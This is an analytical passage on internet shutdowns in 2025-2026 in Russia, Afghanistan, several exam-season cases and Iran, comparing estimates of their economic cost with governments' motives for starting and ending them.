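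Critics see a different motive. *The Great Russian Firewall* (2025), from the Warsaw research centre OSW, argues that the Kremlin wants a self-contained internet that keeps Russians away from independent news and makes it harder for them to organise. OSW linked this to the parliamentary elections of September 2026. Kolomychenko notes that officials in Ulyanovsk, a region that does not border Ukraine, said some districts would have no mobile internet until the war ends. This is weak evidence against the official reason, because Ukrainian drones can fly more than 1,000 kilometres. The 16-kilobyte limit and the blocks on messaging apps are stronger evidence, because they do little or nothing to stop a drone. Restrictions on mobile data also continued after the elections.

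Officials probably have both motives. The drone threat can explain why they started cutting mobile data, and the wish to control information may explain why they have been slow to find a less disruptive defence.

### How whitelists work

When a Russian operator applies a whitelist, phones stay connected to the network, but the operator's equipment inspects the traffic and lets through only what belongs to approved services. The first list included:

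- Gosuslugi, the government services portal
- Yandex, Russia's main search and taxi company
- VK and its new messaging app, MAX
- the video site Rutube
- the online marketplaces Ozon and Wildberries

By December 2025 the authorities had added parliament, the ministries, the post office, Alfa Bank and some state-controlled news outlets to the whitelist. In November 2026 the list had more than 900 services, including the national instant bank transfer system, according to Kommersant's *Шадаев заявил о близости предела для расширения «белого списка»* (2026).

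Russia's digital ministry compiles the whitelist by starting with popular Russian sites, adding proposals from federal and regional authorities, and clearing the selection with the security agencies. The lists are not public, and Aris (2026), in *Russia's mobile internet 'whitelist' mode has quietly become permanent*, reports that they differ by operator and region. To qualify, a service must generally keep its servers in Russia and block users who hide their location.

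A whitelist lowers the state's own losses. People can still use government services, vote online and send money. The largest online shops keep selling and paying tax, and mobile operators keep customers who might otherwise cancel. Kolomychenko adds that officials wanted to avoid a public backlash.

Most businesses get no such protection. Russia has more than 6 million companies and sole traders, so the whitelist has fewer than one service for every 6,000 of them. A small shop can still sell through Ozon if it pays Ozon's commission, so some of its trade moves to the big platforms instead of disappearing. Companies left off the list complain of unfair competition. Kolomychenko found that the only private companies on the list in 2025 had excellent Kremlin connections. For example, VK's head is the son of a deputy chief of staff to the president. Some members of the ruling group may therefore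 gain from a shutdown that harms the economy as a whole.

The whitelists have also worked badly. In late July 2026 Sberbank, the country's largest bank, would not load on any of the four main networks during restrictions. Some approved sites carried banned content or advertised VPNs, according to Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry tries to crack down on banned sites* (2026). The Moscow Times' *Интернет-операторам велели создать для россиян отдельную сеть из сайтов «белого списка»* (2026) reports that the Digital Development Ministry told hosting companies to move whitelisted sites into separate ranges of internet addresses, a plan the FSB security service had approved. Operators can filter more precisely if approved and unapproved sites don't share addresses.

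In December 2025 Kolomychenko thought the Kremlin was unlikely to make whitelists the norm soon, because filtering equipment could not handle a list long enough for the whole economy and many Russian firms rely on foreign hosting and software updates. The argument about equipment has held up, since the digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said in November 2026 that the list had almost reached its limit. But the government went ahead with whitelists without covering the whole economy. Aris cites data from about a billion sessions showing that only 30.5% of mobile sessions in central Russia ran without restrictions in July 2026.

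### The shutdowns reach Moscow

In March 2026 central Moscow and St Petersburg also lost mobile internet, and the restrictions lasted almost three weeks. The Kremlin cited "security measures". Residents carried cash and took screenshots of directions before leaving home, according to The Moscow Times' *In Moscow, a Week of Mobile Internet Shutdowns* (2026). Others turned to landlines and pagers, according to Chatham House's *Moscow internet blackouts* (2026).

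Estimates of what this cost Moscow vary widely. In *Russia accelerates internet shutdowns* (2026), OSW gives a preliminary figure of 1 billion roubles ($12.5 million) a day and warns that the cost may be several times higher because firms also had to pay to adapt. The Internet Protection Society, a Russian digital rights group, estimated 4.8 billion roubles a day for mobile outages at their peak and 9.6 billion for all internet outages in the city, according to The Moscow Times (2026). Moscow's output is very roughly 100 billion roubles a day, so the estimates range from about 1% to almost 10% of it.

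People in the Russian provinces had lived without stable mobile internet for months, especially at night, when drones might attack oil depots. Shiryaev (2026), in *What Are the Costs for Russia and the Kremlin*, argues that the same problem became a major event in Moscow because its residents are better connected and more active on social media. OSW reports criticism from both the public and people within the establishment.

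The authorities restored mobile internet in Moscow by early April but cut it again before the Victory Day holiday in May. In June operators warned of further cuts that would affect taxis, deliveries and car-sharing (Antipov, 2026, *Операторы предупредили москвичей о возможном отключении мобильного интернета*).

Moscow still did better than the border regions:

| Region | Mobile sessions without restrictions, July 2026 | Change since January |
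|---|---|---|
| Moscow | about 49% | up 4.7 points |
| Bryansk | about 12% | down 70.6 points |
| Kursk | about 12% | down 69.8 points |
| Belgorod | about 12% | down 65.8 points |

This pattern is consistent with the government easing restrictions where they cost the most and annoyed the most influential people, but also with it simply responding to drones, since the three border regions are closest to the fighting. The figures cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

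The losses have also put little pressure on mobile operators, which are well placed to complain to officials. In the first half of 2026, mobile data use fell by 22% nationally and by as much as 40% in some regions. CNews' *Россияне массово отказываются от мобильного интернета* (2026) attributes the fall to the constant restrictions. But operators usually sell data and calls together, so customers still pay for data they cannot use, and operators' revenue has hardly fallen. Some customers have started switching providers.

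On November 23, 2026, customers of all five operators in Moscow and St Petersburg complained of disruptions. Whitelisted services and home Wi-Fi also failed, according to Antipov (2026) in *«Белый список» не спас, домашний Wi-Fi тоже подводит*. The complaints alone don't show that anyone ordered a shutdown. If officials did order one, they had begun to restrict the fixed lines that homes and offices used during mobile shutdowns.

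### Afghanistan's two days offline

The Taliban also began with partial shutdowns. On September 15, 2025, they suspended fibre-optic internet in the northern province of Balkh. The provincial governor's spokesman said the Taliban's leader, Hibatullah Akhundzada, had ordered this to "prevent vice". Similar cuts followed in at least nine other provinces over the next two days. In some provinces the authorities later reconnected government offices, banks, commercial centres and UN offices, according to *Out of reach* (2025), a study by the UN mission in Afghanistan (UNAMA) based on 111 interviews. A vice president of the Afghan Chamber of Commerce warned that 80% of business was conducted online, DW reports.

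At 5 p.m. on September 29, the fibre network went down across Afghanistan, without public warning and with no such exemptions. Phone calls and text messages stopped too. Nearly all banks closed, cash machines failed, and money changers shut because they could not check rates or process transfers. CBS News reports that flights stopped when air traffic control systems went offline. Customs officers could not process entry records, and hundreds of trucks waited at the Zaranj crossing from Iran. According to AFP's *Error 404* (2025), people in Herat and Kandahar travelled to border towns to pick up a foreign signal.

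A doctor in Badghis told UNAMA that five malnourished children died on the first night of the shutdown because the hospital was short of staff and could not call doctors in. A health worker in Zabul said three children died because the hospital could not reach relatives to bring blood. UNAMA did not try to estimate a national death toll.

The Taliban's own government stopped working properly. Police passed messages by radio and motorcycle, and offices could not process passports. In The New York Times' *Afghanistan's digital dark age*, a police officer in Kabul said his colleagues carried out no investigations for two days because they normally share crime reports on WhatsApp. Rumours spread that American troops had landed or that a coup was under way. One journalist told UNAMA that some Taliban members had tried to flee and others felt betrayed.

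Service returned at about 5 p.m. on October 1, after 48 hours.

### Who reversed the order

The Taliban have never officially explained the shutdown or its end. The evidence that Akhundzada ordered the shutdown is fairly strong. A Taliban official said so on the day service returned, according to Afghanistan International's *Internet Restored On Prime Minister’s Orders, Says Taliban Official* (2025), and such an order also fits Akhundzada's earlier ones in the provinces.

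The same official said that the prime minister, Hassan Akhund, ordered the reconnection. A BBC investigation published in January 2026 found that the deputy prime minister, Abdul Ghani Baradar, and the ministers of the interior, defence and communications had pressed Akhund to act, according to Asia-Plus' *Split within the Taliban*. They belong to a Kabul-based group that wants a working state and some contact with other countries. Akhundzada governs from Kandahar, in the south, and prefers isolation.

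The interior minister, Sirajuddin Haqqani, had reportedly already tried and failed to persuade Akhundzada in person. Afghanistan International's *Taliban Interior Minister Fails To Reverse Internet Ban* (2025) reports that he travelled to Kandahar on the Friday before the national shutdown. If that date is right, he went either to protest against the provincial cuts or to prevent a national one.

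It is less certain that the ministers defied their leader. The deputy UN envoy, Gagnon, stated as fact that the "more pragmatic faction" had reversed the decision because it was so disruptive (*Transcript of the briefing by DSRSG Gagnon to the Security Council*, 2025). The UN Secretary-General's *The situation in Afghanistan and its implications for international peace and security* (2025) said only that Akhund had reportedly made the decision. The New York Times heard that officials had restored access "with or without" Akhundzada's approval but could not verify this. The Taliban's spokesman called the BBC report unfounded, according to Dawn's *Taliban leader's speech lays bare 'Kandahar vs Kabul' divide* (2026).

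Akhundzada may have agreed to back down and let the prime minister take responsibility. The UN Security Council's *Sixteenth report of the Analytical Support and Sanctions Monitoring Team* (2025) describes his position as secure and the movement as still largely obedient, which would be a little surprising if there had just been an open revolt. Whether or not he agreed, pressure from senior officials whose ministries had stopped working is the best available explanation for the reversal.

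Akhundzada continued to restrict the internet, but with measures that do not stop banks, customs or flights. From October 7 the authorities limited access to popular social media platforms, according to AP's *Taliban internet and social media restrictions violate Afghan rights, U.N. experts say* (2025). In June 2026 they banned government workers from using smartphones and threatened those who disobeyed with dismissal or jail, as AFP's *Afghan government workers face sack, jail after smartphone ban begins* (2026) reports. The workers could still use phone calls and email.

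### Exam shutdowns in Iraq, Jordan and Algeria

Governments impose exam shutdowns to stop pupils from leaking or sharing the questions. Top10VPN estimates that these shutdowns cost the world economy more than $140 million in 2025, 65% less than the year before, which implies about $400 million in 2024. They are nearly as frequent as the shutdowns Top10VPN classes as information control, but most last only a few hours.

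Iraq has used the broadest method, cutting the internet nationwide 36 times in 2025, typically for about two hours early in the morning. At two hours each, the cuts total 72 hours. West's formula, with the average digital share for developing countries, gives a loss of about $110 million. The real loss is probably lower, since most shops and offices are closed at that time and customers can buy later in the day. Iraqi officials have chosen hours when businesses use the internet least, but hospitals and night-shift workers may still need it then.

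Jordan restricted only messaging apps, for no more than 90 minutes at a time, and only through a small number of cell towers near exam centres. The effect was too small for Top10VPN to include in its totals. Pupils near the towers could not easily send one another answers. It is unknown whether this prevented as much cheating as Iraq's method, but it shows that a government can act against exam leaks without disconnecting everyone.

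Algeria has narrowed its exam shutdowns and may have ended them. In 2018 it cut off the whole country for an hour at the start of each school-leaving exam. Access Now reports that it blocked messaging apps in 2025, while Top10VPN reports that it blocked nothing that year.

Nobody has shown that economic losses persuaded Jordan or Algeria to change their exam shutdowns. Public complaints, better security in exam halls or a wish to look modern could also explain the changes. Exam shutdowns are easier to narrow than most because officials know when and where pupils will sit the exam, whereas Russian officials do not know where the next drone will fly.

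### Do losses end shutdowns?

If total losses determined when governments ended shutdowns, Russia should have been the first to stop. The estimate of Afghanistan's loss below uses West's formula and the same assumptions as the estimate for Iraq.

| Shutdown | Estimated loss | Share of annual GDP | What the government did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, 2025 | $11.9 billion | 0.5% | Continued and extended the whitelist |
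| Iraq, exams in 2025 | $110 million | 0.04% | Repeated the cuts in each exam period |
| Afghanistan, 48 hours in 2025 | $5 million | 0.03% | Restored access |

The formula surely understates Afghanistan's loss, because it does not properly account for phone calls, closed banks and grounded flights. But the country produces less than $100 million in two days, so even a complete halt to the economy would have cost under 1% of Top10VPN's estimate for Russia.

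Comparing daily losses as a share of output is fairer, and it partly supports the view that costs end shutdowns. By these estimates, Afghanistan lost about 5% of its output each day, ten times Russia's average rate for 2025. The Taliban also had no reason to expect the losses to stop on their own, whereas Iraqi officials knew access would return within hours.

The Taliban have accepted heavy economic losses from other policies, however, so who lost internet access probably mattered more than how much money the country lost. Their ban on growing opium poppies was in its third year in 2025, and rural incomes had fallen by 48%, according to figures that Gagnon gave the Security Council. Farmers bore most of that loss, whereas the internet shutdown disabled the ministries, banks and police in Kabul, whose leaders could act to end it.

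The threats also differed. Drones were hitting Russian refineries and airports, so officials had a reason to keep restricting mobile data even when it was expensive. Akhundzada wanted to prevent immorality, and the ministers in Kabul may not have considered that urgent enough to justify closing the banks. There are too few cases to tell how much of the difference came from the threat and how much from who bore the losses.

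Governments sometimes make exemptions before a shutdown has failed. The Taliban had reconnected banks and offices in some provinces before they cut off the whole country, banks and offices included. Russia introduced whitelists within months of the first mobile shutdowns, well before the long restrictions in Moscow. Such exemptions can prolong a shutdown, because they protect the people best able to get it reversed and leave small firms and ordinary users with most of the losses.

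Russia's mobile operators have proposed going further. In spring 2026 the head of VimpelCom, one of the largest, suggested giving full access to subscribers whom an operator can confidently identify as human and restricting only suspicious connections. This would reduce the economic damage more than a longer whitelist could and restore normal internet to many more people. It would also let operators decide access person by person, as Iran does with its tiered system.

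## Iran: from the 2019 protests to the long shutdown of 2026

Iran's government has disrupted internet access nationwide five times since 2019, three times during protests and twice during wars. The latest and longest shutdown began on February 28, 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and kept most of the country's 90 million people off the global internet for 87 days. A month earlier, the communications minister had publicly estimated the cost of a day of disruption, which few governments have done before starting a long national shutdown.

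### Shutdowns in 2019, 2022 and 2025

In November 2019 the government raised the price of petrol, and protests spread to cities across the country. The authorities cut mobile and fixed-line internet for about six days. Aceto and colleagues note that the method varied between providers and that people could still reach some domestic services. Security forces killed at least several hundred people, and people outside Iran saw little of the killing until the connection returned.

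Protests broke out in September 2022 after Mahsa Amini, a young woman, died in the custody of the morality police. The authorities cut mobile data at night and blocked more apps and the protocols that VPNs use. The head of a Tehran Chamber of Commerce commission claimed that businesses lost about $2.4 billion, according to *What Is the Impact of Internet Shutdowns on Iran's Economy?* by Factnameh, a Persian-language fact-checking service. That would equal the losses from about nine weeks of total shutdown at the daily rate the communications ministry estimated in 2026. Either the claim is exaggerated or it includes losses from the blocks on Instagram and WhatsApp, which lasted much longer than the night-time cuts.

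During the 12-day war with Israel in June 2025, the authorities cut internet traffic by about 90% by filtering it at the national gateway. They said this would deter Israeli cyberattacks. They had some reason to worry, because that month hackers disrupted Bank Sepah, a large state bank, and destroyed about $90 million held at an Iranian cryptocurrency exchange. People who lost WhatsApp and their VPNs turned to Iranian apps such as Bale, which many had avoided for fear of surveillance, according to Deccan Herald's *Shutting down the web won't shut out spies*.

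### The domestic network

Those apps run on the National Information Network, a state-controlled domestic network. When someone in Iran opens a banking app, the request goes from the phone to the mobile operator and on to the bank's servers without leaving Iran. The state telecom company can therefore block all traffic that crosses the border without stopping payments. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka consider this network the basis of Iran's long shutdowns, because it keeps government and other critical services working.

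In October 2024, the authorities prepared the banks for a shutdown by moving bank and payment systems to a setting called Iran Access, which blocks connections from abroad. They justified the move as protection against attacks that flood a site with traffic. Filterwatch (2024), a digital rights project that monitors Iranian censorship, heard that the order came from above the banks and had no end date. Once the banks could serve customers without foreign connections, a national shutdown threatened them much less.

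The domestic network protects the state better than it protects small firms. A tax office has its servers, staff and users inside the country. But a clothing seller who finds buyers on Instagram, a programmer with foreign clients and a shop whose website is hosted by a German company all depend on servers abroad.

### The January protests

The free-market price of a dollar in Iran rose from 820,500 rials at the end of 2024 to 1.42 million a year later, according to *Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience* (2026). Protests over the economy broke out in late December 2025, and from December 29 the authorities cut or slowed internet connections in parts of Tehran and several other cities. On the evening of January 8 they cut off the whole country. The crackdown on the protests killed thousands of people, according to the US-based rights group HRANA, cited in Al-Monitor's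 *Greetings after 88 days* (2026).

At first the authorities also cut landlines, the domestic network and even the SIM cards they normally exempt from filtering. They temporarily gave up the services that the domestic network exists to protect, which suggests they saw the protests as a serious threat.

Estimates of the blackout's length range from 10 to 20 days. Aceto and colleagues count to January 18, when a little traffic first reappeared, and Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count to January 25. Cloudflare (2026), a company that carries traffic for many of the world's websites, saw brief returns on January 21 and 25 and a fuller recovery only from January 27, so the usual figure of about 20 days is reasonable. Even then, access was only partly restored. The authorities whitelisted Google, Gmail, ChatGPT and the app stores but blocked WhatsApp, and traffic in late January reached only about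 a quarter of its earlier level.

### The wartime shutdown

Traffic collapsed again at about 10:30 a.m. Tehran time on February 28. It stayed under 1% of its earlier level for nearly all of the next seven weeks and recovered only slightly before late May. NetBlocks counted 2,093 hours of near-total isolation by the time access began to return on May 26, according to the Miami Herald's *Iran's Internet restored for some after 88 days of blackout*. That is 87 days and five hours, which matches Cloudflare's start and end times. News reports say 88 days because they count both the first and last days. Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka count 86 because they start from March 1, when their scans show the full collapse.

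On April 5 NetBlocks called this the longest national shutdown on record (Arab News, *Iran Internet blackout is longest nationwide shutdown on record*, 2026). That claim depends on how a national shutdown is defined. RFE/RL's *Internet Shutdown Adds To The Costs Of War For Iranians* reports that Libya was offline for nearly six months in 2011, and the Internet Society's data include a national shutdown of 102 days. NetBlocks seems to put shutdowns with intermittent access in a different category. But Iran has about 15 times as many people as Libya had then, and Iranians depended on the internet far more. Probably no other shutdown has cut off so many people so completely for so long.

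*The price of access* (Payande, 2026) describes a 40-day war, which would have ended around April 8, so more than half of the shutdown came after the fighting had stopped. heise online's *Welcome back!* reports that after 60 days the president's office had to defend the shutdown against massive criticism.

### Cyberattacks or protests

Officials said the wartime restrictions protected government systems from cyberattacks, while many Iranians believed the government also wanted to make it harder for protests to spread (Sinaiee, 2026, *Iran's digital economy battered by prolonged blackout*).

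The official reason is plausible for the first weeks. Hackers had done real damage in June 2025, and cutting international connections makes it harder for attackers abroad to reach Iranian systems and for informers to report where a missile landed. The authorities also treated satellite internet as a spying tool. In mid-April they arrested four people for allegedly importing Starlink terminals and similar equipment, and accused them of belonging to an American and Israeli espionage network, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran partially restores internet after 88-day blackout* (2026).

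The cyberattack explanation is less convincing for the seven weeks after the fighting, although the government might have kept the shutdown in place because it expected the war to resume. It doesn't explain the January shutdown, when there was no war and the authorities cut landlines, which foreign hackers don't need. The January blackout hid killings while they were happening. After so many deaths, the government had good reason to fear that the protests would start again once people could organise and share pictures.

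Filterwatch's *The Illusion of Reconnection* (2026) makes a weaker argument against the official reason for the shutdown. In May the communications minister, Sattar Hashemi, said that about 500 communications sites had come under attack during the war. Filterwatch concludes from this that cyberattacks continued despite the shutdown. But Hashemi may have meant cell towers and exchanges that missiles had hit, and no shutdown could have protected those.

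On June 13, after the internet came back, online services failed at Bank Melli and three other banks, and some customers still had problems more than three weeks later. Hardliners who supported restrictions blamed the reopening, but the communications ministry rejected this. According to Filterwatch's *From Partial Internet Restoration to Tighter Control Over Data Centers* (2026), no public technical report explains what happened. If the banks were still refusing connections from abroad, as they had since 2024, restoring international connections should have made little difference to them.

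### What a day offline cost

On January 26, Hashemi announced the ministry's estimate that disruption cost the core of the digital economy 500 billion tomans a day (a toman is ten rials). With side effects included, the ministry put the cost to the whole digital economy at 5 trillion tomans a day. Hashemi added that the economy minister thought the loss was greater. The ministry did not explain its calculation.

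Factnameh's *The Economic Impact of Internet Shutdowns in Iran* (2026) converts the 5 trillion tomans into about $38 million at the central bank's exchange rate for January, or $32 million at the free-market rate. The widely reported figure of $35 million is between the two. RFE/RL describes the $35 million as the loss to the core of the digital economy, but the ministry's figure for the core is a tenth of that.

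On April 12 Afshin Kolahi of Iran's Chamber of Commerce put the shutdown's direct loss at $30–40 million a day and the total at $70–80 million. He said this was like losing four B1 bridges a day, referring to a large road bridge that American strikes had partly destroyed ten days earlier. He also compared it to two medium-sized power plants, but at the $1–3 million per megawatt he quoted, $80 million would buy at most 80 megawatts, enough for one small plant.

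Two other estimates come from formulas. Forbes reported a loss of $1.56 million an hour, or about $37 million a day, based on NetBlocks' COST tool. Factnameh multiplied a daily GDP of $1,016 million by the digital economy's 4% share and got $40.6 million a day. The shares below use the same daily GDP.

| Estimate | Loss per day | Share of daily GDP | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministry, narrow | $3–4 million | 0.3–0.4% | Core of the digital economy |
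| Chamber of Commerce, direct | $30–40 million | 3–4% | Direct losses, method not explained |
| Ministry, broad | $32–38 million | 3–4% | Whole digital economy with side effects |
| COST, as reported by Forbes | $37 million | 4% | Digital share of GDP, with adjustments |
| Factnameh | $41 million | 4% | All output of the digital economy |
| Chamber of Commerce, total | $70–80 million | 7–8% | Direct losses plus about the same again |

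Four of the six estimates are close to $40 million, but their agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks because most of them probably assume that a shutdown costs about as much as the digital economy produces. Factnameh's formula relies entirely on that assumption. A deputy minister said in February that the digital share had fallen from 4.72% to about 4%, while Sinaiee's figure of 5–6% would raise Factnameh's result to $51–61 million.

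Iranian ride-hailing apps and online shops could keep working on the domestic network, so the digital economy did not lose all its output. But workshops, advertisers and exporters outside the digital sector also lost sales. Kolahi accounted for these losses only by roughly doubling the figure for direct losses, and Factnameh found no documented estimate of them.

### The effect of the exchange rate

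Dollar figures for Iran go out of date quickly. Converting the ministry's 5 trillion tomans at later exchange rates makes the same loss look as much as half smaller. The last two rates in the table are implied by currency conversions in Filterwatch's *A Fraying Connection* (2026) and Digital Impact Lab's *Iran Digital Pulse, September 2026* (2026).

| Exchange rate | Tomans per dollar | 5 trillion tomans in dollars |
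|---|---|---|
| Central bank's exchange, January 2026 | 131,000 | $38 million |
| Free market, January 2026 | 156,000 | $32 million |
| Summer 2026 | about 190,000 | $26 million |
| Autumn 2026 | 220,000–264,000 | $19–23 million |

The exchange rate also distorts the shares of GDP. Factnameh's daily GDP comes from an IMF figure of $371 billion for 2025, when a dollar cost fewer tomans on average than in January 2026. Converting the loss at the newer rate and GDP at the older one understates the loss as a share of GDP. With the IMF's figure of $300 billion for 2026, which *Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience* cites, the ministry's broad estimate rises to 3.9–4.6% of daily GDP.

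Calculating in tomans avoids the problem. Iran's central bank put 2024 GDP at $294 billion, which at an average of 68,000 tomans to the dollar is about 55 trillion tomans a day. The ministry's 5 trillion would be 9% of that. Prices had probably risen by more than half by January 2026, so the real share was perhaps 5–6%, higher than the 3–4% calculated in dollars.

The two shutdowns of 2026 together lasted about 107 days. Factnameh's formula gives a loss of $4.3 billion for that period, or 1.2% of annual GDP, and Kolahi's total gives $7.5–8.6 billion, or 2–2.3%. Top10VPN estimated losses of about 0.5% of GDP for Russia in 2025 and about 3.5% for Myanmar in 2021.

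### Who lost work

Kolahi said 300,000 to 500,000 people in small internet-dependent businesses were at risk of losing their jobs, and few had any insurance. Hashemi had said in January that the digital economy employed about 10 million people directly and indirectly. That would be around two in five Iranian workers. Since the sector produces 4% of GDP, the figure must include almost anyone who uses the internet for work. Kolahi's estimate is more useful, though it counts jobs at risk rather than jobs lost.

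The owner of an embroidery workshop told followers online that the shutdown had reduced the workshop's staff from 37 to 5. A podcaster lost all income from YouTube and Instagram, could not pay loan instalments and had to sell equipment. In Payande's interviews, business owners and technicians described layoffs in software, marketing and finance. The war would have eliminated some of these jobs even without the shutdown, and nobody has separated the effects of the two.

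Women were especially exposed. Many had started or worked in small online firms before the war, according to Kaviani in *Žene snose najveći teret blokade interneta u Iranu*. DW quotes Solmaz Eikder of Filterwatch as saying that women in small towns and villages sold dried fruit, clothes and food online, and that many families depended on this income. Much of this trade is informal, so the cost formulas probably miss it.

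### Selling access back

Tiered access gives approved people far more of the internet than a whitelist does. Iran already had some tiered access before 2026, through "white" SIM cards that let well-connected people bypass filtering. Filterwatch's *Iran's Two-Tier Internet* (2025) described a system in which the public paid high prices while a select few had unfiltered access.

During the January blackout, the idea spread to business. In a pilot at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce, traders could get online if they proved their identity in person, registered a fixed internet address and promised in writing not to misuse it. After meetings between digital firms and senior officials, telecom companies developed a paid service called Internet Pro, meant to keep commercial users connected through future shutdowns. News of it came out days before the war.

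State-backed operators began selling Internet Pro to selected businesses in April. On April 13, the day after Kolahi's speech, the Chamber of Commerce confirmed that 91,000 holders of its commercial cards would be invited to register. Even if all of them signed up, they would make up only about one in 800 of Iran's internet users.

Mehdi Omidvar, spokesman for the Guilds Chamber, which represents shops and trades, pointed out that a seller with internet access earns nothing if the customers are offline. Internet Pro was therefore more useful to an importer who needed to email a supplier in China than to a shop that sold through Instagram.

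Everyone else could turn to the black market. Payande found that people bought "configurations", custom settings that opened a route to the global internet, for 4–7 million rials a gigabyte (about $2.60 to $4.50 at January's free-market rate). Before the war, a gigabyte had cost about 100,000 rials. Starlink terminals that sold for about $550 in neighbouring countries cost up to $2,000 in Iran. The configurations seemed to rely on a few controlled gateways, so some sellers may have had help from people inside the system.

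Many Iranians believe that the Revolutionary Guards and the bodies that filter the internet profit from the VPN trade. Digital Impact Lab, which reviews Iranian posts on X, found that posts in September often repeated this accusation but gave no evidence. Estimates of annual VPN sales ranged from 12 trillion tomans, a figure used by a government vice president, to 105 trillion, and neither figure had a published source. If insiders do profit, they benefit from the restrictions much as whitelisted companies do in Russia.

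### How the shutdown ended

By May, senior officials disagreed openly about the shutdown. On May 12 President Masoud Pezeshkian created a committee on internet policy under First Vice President Mohammad Reza Aref. This let the president bypass the Supreme Council of Cyberspace, an older policy body with hardline members. Four days later one of those members, Rasoul Jalili, appeared on television and described a system in which users would have to identify themselves, different groups would get different levels of access, and domestic services would replace foreign ones.

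Eleven of the committee's 15 members met on May 25, with military representatives present, and voted 9 to 2 to restore internet access to its state before January. The first connections returned around midday UTC the next day.

Opponents tried to stop this in court. Jalili and three others had complained that the president had no power to create the committee, and on May 26 the Administrative Court of Justice suspended it. The government went ahead anyway. Officials argued that the committee's authority came from the Supreme National Security Council, which outranks the cyberspace council. A legal expert on state television replied that only the supreme leader could authorise a full reopening. On May 28 the government accused the state broadcaster of giving airtime mainly to government critics.

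One of Pezeshkian's deputies also published a poll in which 8.2% of respondents wanted to keep the restrictions, 51.2% wanted to return to the situation before January, and 37.7% wanted unrestricted access. Nearly half said the shutdown had harmed businesses or reduced their income. The side that wanted to reopen the internet chose when to publish these results, but the margin against keeping the restrictions is so large that even a badly biased poll would probably have found a majority against them.

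### Access since May

Connections came back faster than traffic. One widely quoted measure put connectivity at 86% of its earlier level within days, while the network analytics company Kentik found that international traffic had reached only about 60% by May 29. Connectivity measures count the machines that respond, while traffic shows how much data people can send and receive. Machine counts can be very misleading. After the reopening, Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka saw 3.6 times as many Iranian addresses as before January, mostly because equipment at the national gateway was sending fake replies.

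Filterwatch believes the government reopened the gateways to make access look normal while it kept restricting bandwidth. War damage or business closures could explain some of the shortfall in traffic, but traffic stopped rising in June and was still below its earlier level on July 23. Filterwatch also found signs of deliberate interference, including artificial delays and blocks on a common type of connection that many VPNs use.

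Iran's data centers did not get their full connections back either. In June the authorities made stable access conditional on identifying customers, which would help them find servers that run VPNs. The main fixed-line company also shrank its data allowances, which raised the effective price of some packages by about half. *Iran's Internet* (Novak, 2026), published on an opposition site, still describes rising prices and restricted connections on December 1.

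Most internet users still use foreign platforms despite the restrictions. In a government-commissioned survey of 4,060 people in June, 74.4% of internet users said they used VPNs or similar tools, and 71.5% used international social media.

Officials still disagree about what to do next. In June Hashemi said that shutdowns should have time limits and a transparent process, according to the Iranian technology site Digiato. Heise online's *Irans Vizepräsident erklärt Internetsperren für gescheitert* (2026) reports that in September Aref called internet blocks a failure and argued that widespread VPN use weakened the state's security. Days earlier, lawmakers had received a bill to tighten censorship and limit access, according to RFE/RL's *Iran Moves To Tighten Grip On The Internet With New Bill*.

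### Could Iran afford it?

Estimated losses of $35 million to $80 million a day did not stop Iran's government from shutting down the internet in 2026. Hashemi announced the ministry's estimate in January, and the government cut off the country again a month later. That shutdown continued for 44 days after Kolahi presented the Chamber's higher estimate to officials and members of parliament.

The loss was large, but the state could bear it. *Cognitive Warfare, Hybrid Pressure, and Sovereign Resilience* cites an IMF forecast that Iran's GDP would fall by 6.1% in 2026. If the two shutdowns cost 1.2–2.3% of GDP, they could account for between a fifth and just over a third of that fall. Most of the loss fell on private firms and their workers because the domestic network kept banks and government offices open, and a firm such as an embroidery workshop could go bankrupt without affecting the state's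 ability to pay its soldiers.

The economic losses probably helped end the shutdown. Businesses had complained for weeks, and the president's side pointed to lost income when it defended the reopening. But the daily loss was roughly the same in March as in May, so it cannot explain the timing on its own. The end of the fighting cannot fully explain it either, since the shutdown continued for another seven weeks. OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026) reports that the easing came as a more lasting truce seemed near. The best explanation is that the threat was receding while the losses accumulated, and that Pezeshkian then found a way around the officials who wanted to keep the restrictions.

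In July, air strikes resumed in southern Iran and put 116 cell towers in Hormozgan Province out of service, but Kentik's data up to July 23 show no new national blackout. This suggests that war alone is not enough reason for the government to order one. Its experience in the spring may have made it more reluctant, though the July attacks were also more limited than those in February.

Iranian officials still want to be able to cut the country off from the internet. On September 30 Mohammad Hafez Hakami, a deputy communications minister, said that if Starlink spread widely, the state could no longer cut the internet in a crisis and would have to cut the electricity instead. A power cut would also stop banks, hospitals, water pumps and government offices, while anyone with a satellite terminal and a generator could stay online. Digital Impact Lab interprets the remark mainly as an attempt to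 discourage people from buying terminals.

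## Why governments accept the losses, and whether shutdowns work

Iran's government had an official estimate of what a day offline would cost, and a month later it cut the country off from the internet for 87 days. Early writers on the internet and politics expected economic losses to restrain governments much more than this. They thought rulers would have to choose between controlling information and having a modern economy.

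### The dictator's dilemma

In the early 1990s, few computers outside rich countries could exchange email. *Democracy and Network Interconnectivity* (Kedzie, 1995) tested whether better-connected countries were freer. It compared democracy ratings for about 140 countries, from the think tank Freedom House, with a 16-point score for access to the four main email networks of the time. Each extra point was associated with a democracy rating about 5% higher. GDP per person and schooling had no significant link with democracy once the calculation included email access.

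Kedzie also estimated that better connections made countries richer, and concluded that governments would put economic growth at risk if they suppressed networks to protect their power. Writers came to call this choice the dictator's dilemma. *The Emergent Dictator's Dilemma* (2001) quotes Kedzie's later study for RAND, an American research institute, which has the phrase in its title.

The statistics are weak evidence for such a large claim. Email access and GDP were so closely correlated (0.84) that their effects are hard to separate. Kedzie tried to separate them by using literacy and phone lines to predict email access, which works only if neither affects democracy in any other way. But people who can read newspapers and phone one another can also organise without email. Kedzie also compared countries with and without networks, whereas a government that orders a shutdown is turning off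 an existing network and usually plans to restore it.

The idea returned in the late 2000s as the "digital dictator's dilemma", according to Global Policy's *Political and Economic Tradeoffs*. In *The Dictators' Digital Dilemma*, Howard, Agarwal and Hussain (2011) collected 606 incidents between 1995 and 2010 in which authorities in 99 countries interfered with digital networks. Authoritarian states accounted for 52% of the incidents and established democracies for 39%.

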